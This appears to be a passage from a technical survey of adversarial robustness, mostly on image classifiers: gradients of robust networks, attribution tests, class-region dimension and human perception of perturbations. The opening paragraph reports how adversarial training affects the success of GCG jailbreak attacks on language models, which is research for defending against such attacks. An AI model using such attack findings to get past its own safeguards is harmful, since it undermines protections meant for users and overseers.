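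Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for one was too wide to show whether the training required grows more slowly than model size. All of these models faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training. When Howe and colleagues trained them with random tokens instead, GCG's success rate did not fall to 10% at any model size, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Canale's analysis also held the attacker's effort fixed. Howe and colleagues had found that, for a given model size, extra computing currently helps the attacker more than the defender.

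### Perturbations outside the training budget

The robustness of image classifiers also depends on the attacks used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger changes.

A larger set of ordinary training images might help models handle unfamiliar changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks added geometric masks or objects, corrupted the image or changed its artistic style. The changes are often visible but leave the main object recognisable, and the attacks don't use the network's gradients.

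A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' average success rate, or about 13 points over the whole range of dataset sizes. A tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these simple fits don't separate the two effects. Attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time against the most robust model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected dataset far smaller than some of the others.

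Such results are poor evidence about robustness to small worst-case perturbations. The ordinary Swin Transformer mentioned earlier was also a capable modern network, yet it had zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Zimmerli and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet with geometric masks over half of the training images. The networks learned to handle masks with new shapes but not new colours. Six people with no time limit classified masked images from ten ImageNet classes and were more than 93% accurate at every mask strength. Several networks that had not been trained on masks did much worse, even with the faintest mask.

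The gap to human vision is also wide on images that start from noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that even the most robust networks they examined confidently assign classes to a vast range of images that people would not put in those classes.

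## What following the input gradient produces

If the input gradient contains what a network has learned, following it far enough should turn noise or a picture of something else into a picture of the target class. Attackers keep their changes to the image small, but researchers can remove that limit and see what appears.

For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the gradient toward "7" is a multiple of w₇ − w₃ on every image. Apart from the constants, the classifier uses only these weight differences to tell the digits apart, so the gradient contains everything it has learned about how they differ. Yet adding the weight differences to a 3 doesn't draw a 7, because the pattern looks unrelated to either digit. A gradient that looks like noise may therefore still contain information that another network can use but a person can't.

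### Drawing with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures using only a targeted attack. They trained ResNet-50s adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. They then minimised the loss for a chosen class by projected gradient descent, but let the image move up to 30 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet. A distance of 40, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, is about 26/255 per pixel value. In a separate test on animal photographs, they took 500 steps and allowed a distance of 300, which barely constrains the image.

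The altered photographs came to resemble the target class. The same method turned horses into zebras, filled in missing parts of pictures and made hand-drawn sketches look like photographs. Ordinary networks don't produce such changes. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, ran large targeted attacks on two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one robust and one ordinary. The attacks added visible features of each target class only when the network was robust. Researchers call gradients that add such features perceptually aligned.

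One failure supports the idea that the input gradient reveals what a network has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier of horses and zebras to resist L∞ perturbations. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and following its gradient to turn zebras into horses did not work as expected.

Some of the realism comes from the starting image. To generate a new picture, Santurkar and colleagues started from a random image drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real pictures of the class. This image is blurry, but it already has typical colours and a rough layout, so the gradient doesn't have to supply them.

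The robust classifier's pictures did well on one measure of quality and poorly on another. The Inception Score is high when a standard classifier labels the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, the pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their Fréchet Inception Distance from real images was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the pictures are adversarial examples, which often fool other networks, so a score based on another network's confidence overstates their quality.

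The robust ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have a more recognisable gradient. A diffusion model can follow a classifier's gradient as it removes noise to steer the image toward a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier's gradient led to better images than an ordinary one's.

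### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

Many methods for explaining a network's decisions use the gradient of a single logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that this gradient can be changed almost arbitrarily without changing any class probability.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose we add ten times the average brightness of 50 pixels that form a star to both logits of the digit classifier. If that average is 0.5, logits of 2 and 0 become 7 and 5, and the probability of "3" is still 0.88. But the derivative of each logit rises by 0.2 at every pixel of the star, which is four times the average weight difference of 0.05. A picture of either logit's gradient now shows a star,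 even though the added term doesn't affect the decision.

The gradient of the loss doesn't have this freedom. For a label t it is

∇ₓ J = −∇ₓ zₜ + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

Adding g to every logit subtracts ∇g in the first term of the cross-entropy loss gradient and adds it back in the second, because the probabilities sum to 1. It therefore doesn't affect attacks on this loss or the images that Santurkar and colleagues made by following the same gradient.

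The loss gradient can also be misleading because it can change a lot when the loss barely changes. For example, if s is the sum of the pixel values, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 s) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its derivative with respect to every pixel by up to 10. Srinivas and Fleuret use a term like this, which is a form of gradient masking, to show that two networks with nearly equal losses can have very different gradients.

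Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients usually have visible structure, since they could look like anything. They treated the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density, so that a larger logit for "dog" means a more probable picture of a dog. The logit's gradient then points toward more probable pictures, and it should look more like a dog when this implicit density matches real photographs more closely.

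To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with an extra penalty called score matching:

sum of the second derivatives of zᵢ with respect to each pixel + ½ ‖∇ₓ zᵢ‖²

Minimising its average over real images fits the implicit density to them. The second term alone is a gradient penalty, much like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used for robustness. Srinivas and Fleuret also trained one network with only a gradient penalty, and another with a reward for large second derivatives, which makes the density worse. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradient from random inputs, and had a separately trained network classify them:

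| Training | Clean accuracy | Generated images given the intended label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reward for a worse density | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of these images looked realistic, and the ordinary network's were noisier than those from the two penalised networks. But guessing among 100 classes would be right 1% of the time, so the ordinary network's images still contained a great deal that another network could use. Its gradient therefore carries information about the class, even though it lacks visible structure. This agrees with the experiments in which networks learned from perturbed images with shifted labels.

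The last row gives a reason not to judge a network by such pictures. The network trained for a worse density was only about three points less accurate than the ordinary one, but far fewer of its images got the intended label.

Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured, but did not test, that adversarial training has a similar effect to score matching, which would explain why robust networks have recognisable gradients. This can't fully explain the pictures made by following the loss gradient, because any part of the density that all classes share cancels out of that gradient.

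### Retraining on the highest-ranked pixels

People can be fooled by a gradient that merely looks reasonable. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, replaced visual judgement with a test of accuracy, which they called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit for every image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives.
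3. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the rest to zero.
4. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If large derivatives mark the pixels that matter for the label, the result should be positive. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels the gradient had ranked lowest. On Fashion MNIST, the gradient of a small fully connected network did no better than a random ranking for most values of k. However, an ordinary network trained on SVHN house numbers passed the test.

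Adversarially trained networks passed on all four datasets, and training with a larger budget raised their results. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, their results were roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary network's. Shah and colleagues got similar results with the gradient of the loss, so the freedom to add a function to every logit can't account for the difference.

In this test, the choice of pixels depends on the first network's prediction, so a new network could learn something about the label from which pixels are blank instead of what the remaining pixels show. To avoid this problem, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information was. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square patch with lines through it, in random order, and only the digit determines the label. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy,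 and blanking out the patch almost never changed a prediction. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients were large on both the digit and the patch, while the robust networks' were large only on the digit.

When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients were large only there. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient for one image is also large in places where the evidence appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. They proved that it happens in a simplified version of the data, for a wide one-hidden-layer network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

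A small example from their experiments shows how leakage relates to vulnerability. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine are zero. A classifier can add up the first five coordinates and use the sign of the total. The derivative of the total is 1 with respect to each of the five, including the four that are zero. An attacker who lowers each of the five by 0.2 brings a total of +1 down to zero.

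A more robust classifier could ignore any value with magnitude below 0.5. After changes of up to 0.35, the empty coordinates would still contribute nothing, and the signal coordinate would still have magnitude at least 0.65. This classifier's derivative is nonzero only at the signal coordinate. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. Ordinary training gave equal derivatives at all five positions, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.35 gave a large derivative only at the signal.

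The ordinary gradient in this example is correct, because a small change to an empty coordinate does affect the output, and an attacker can use it. Its derivatives at empty coordinates are a poor guide to what this input contains, but they reflect what the classifier learned from the whole dataset. The classifier is vulnerable because it responds to faint evidence in every place where strong evidence might have appeared. A different function fits the same data without responding this way.

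### Training for recognisable gradients

All of this shows that robust training makes gradients recognisable. Ganz and colleagues tried the reverse, and trained networks to have recognisable gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss was

J(x, y) + λ Σₜ (1 − cos(∇ₓ zₜ, gₜ))

The sum is over all classes t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the logit's gradient and a chosen target direction gₜ, so it is 1 when the two point the same way. The penalty doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so shrinking the gradient doesn't directly lower it.

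The target directions were of four kinds. Three pointed from the image toward another picture: an arbitrary training picture of class t, the average picture of that class, or the most similar picture in a limited sample from it. The fourth came from a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, with or without a class label. Subtracting the estimate without the label from the estimate with it gives the direction in which class t becomes more probable.

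The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Toward one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Toward a similar picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
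| Toward the diffusion model's direction | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Robustness also rose steadily with the penalty strength λ. With the diffusion model's directions, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 22.53% to 55.39% under L2 attacks and from 0.43% to 23.97% under L∞ attacks. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the method reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 54.90% and 28.30% for adversarial training.

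Hiding gradients from the attacker probably doesn't explain most of the gain in accuracy under attack, though a method that manipulates gradients could have this effect. The figures come from AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on gradients alone, and accuracy falls as expected when the attack budget grows. Doubling the L2 budget to 1 lowered accuracy from 55.39% to 30.43%, and doubling the L∞ budget to 16/255 lowered it from 23.97% to 1.92%. But Ganz and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically for their networks, and such attacks have lowered the figures for other defences.

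It is less clear whether the gradients' resemblance to objects protects these networks. The direction toward one arbitrary picture of a frog has little to do with how a particular dog could be made to look like a frog, yet using it as the target gave most of the L2 robustness of the best target. If the logits were zₜ = −½‖x − rₜ‖², where rₜ is the chosen picture for class t, their gradients would be exactly rₜ − x, and the classifier would pick the class with the nearest picture. That classifier is very smooth, though inaccurate on photographs. The penalty may therefore help mainly by making the network smoother.

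In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, penalising only the gradient's length also made the gradient look more like the object. This contradicts a remark by Ganz and colleagues that such penalties don't have this effect. Training for either a less sensitive function or a more recognisable gradient seems to produce both.

As with the earlier gradient penalties, gradient descent could still train these networks when their input gradients were controlled. Clean accuracy fell by 15 points on CIFAR-10 with the diffusion model's directions, but it doesn't always fall. Adding the penalty to TRADES, another form of adversarial training, raised clean accuracy from 83.04% to 84.59% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.54% to 45.78%.

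### How widely a class spreads through image space

Salvatore and colleagues measured where the gradient leads from pure noise. For each class, they sampled the region of all possible images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They drew each pixel value at random between 0 and 1, then followed the gradient of the log probability, clipping values that left the permitted range, until the probability passed 0.9.

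They described the spread of these samples by the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. If the third has a hundredth of the variance of each of the other two, d is 2.02.

On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the results were:

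| Images | Effective dimension |
| --- | --- |
| Samples from an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 |

A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave the same order. On ImageNet, the figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, behaved the same way. Its samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and had about the same effective dimension as those for a string of random letters.

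Salvatore and colleagues believe this causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to it. In their simplified model, the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, and the squared distance from a random image to it contains the term (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, this term is about 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060.

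Tests of the idea used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and excluded those with gradient masking, because sampling them would take much more computation. The more robust networks had clearly lower effective dimensions. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from noise to the region rose from almost zero to about 600. Distances from real images followed the same pattern.

The samples produced by Salvatore and colleagues reflect less well on robust networks than those of Santurkar and colleagues. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable. One with 71.07% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with its lowest effective dimensions (80 to 140), but most of its other samples still looked like noise. Santurkar and colleagues started with the colours and layout of the class and took a fixed number of steps, while Salvatore and colleagues started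 with noise and stopped at the threshold.

The stopping rule also affects what the effective dimension means. If an image has a probability above 0.9, so do all images very close to it, so the region has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust. The participation ratio instead describes the samples. For an ordinary network, a tiny change to the noise is enough to pass the threshold, so the samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The measured value of 3,060 therefore means that the region comes close to almost every noise image. This is nearly the same fact as the short distance, so the correlation between dimension and distance is partly built into the method.

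The 0.9 threshold is another complication. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, but robust ones give them only 0.6 to 0.7. To pass 0.9, a robust network must be more confident than it usually is about real photographs, and that alone means its samples have to move farther from the noise. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by ten would also move the 0.9 boundary away from the noise, without making the network more robust.

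Even a perfect correlation across 18 networks couldn't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nearly all the robust networks had some form of adversarial training, which could reduce the dimension and the vulnerability separately, or reduce the dimension only because it makes the network less sensitive. Separating these possibilities would require lowering the dimension by other means, with confidence held equal, and then attacking the network. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger claim, that robustness is impossible without a lower dimension, also needs an argument that rules out robust networks without one, including kinds not yet tested.

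The finding that even robust networks confidently label noise-like images is better supported than the explanation based on it. A network can evidently resist small changes to photographs without behaving sensibly on all other inputs.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that ordinary networks' adversarial perturbations have some effect on people. They should have no effect if the networks use patterns that people can't perceive at all.

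Earlier experiments disagreed about how far people share a network's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* concludes that people can reliably predict a machine's label. This held for collages of features, handwritten digits, ordinary photographs, three-dimensional objects and images that look like television static. Many of these images aren't faintly perturbed photographs, so they don't test robustness at 8/255.

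*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the conclusion. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses. If only one of the offered labels fits a colour in the image, people can pick the network's answer without perceiving the object. Agreement fell almost to chance in five experiments that controlled for the choice of images, the labels on offer, the attack and the network's training data.

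These results can be reconciled if a perturbation shifts people's answers slightly on average but rarely changes what they recognise. People would then be slightly sensitive to non-robust features, while ordinary networks give those features far more weight.

Perturbations made on a robust network affect people much more. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks on the record CIFAR-10 network sometimes made people choose the same wrong class as the network. The perturbations were still within 8/255, so their size alone doesn't determine whether they affect people.
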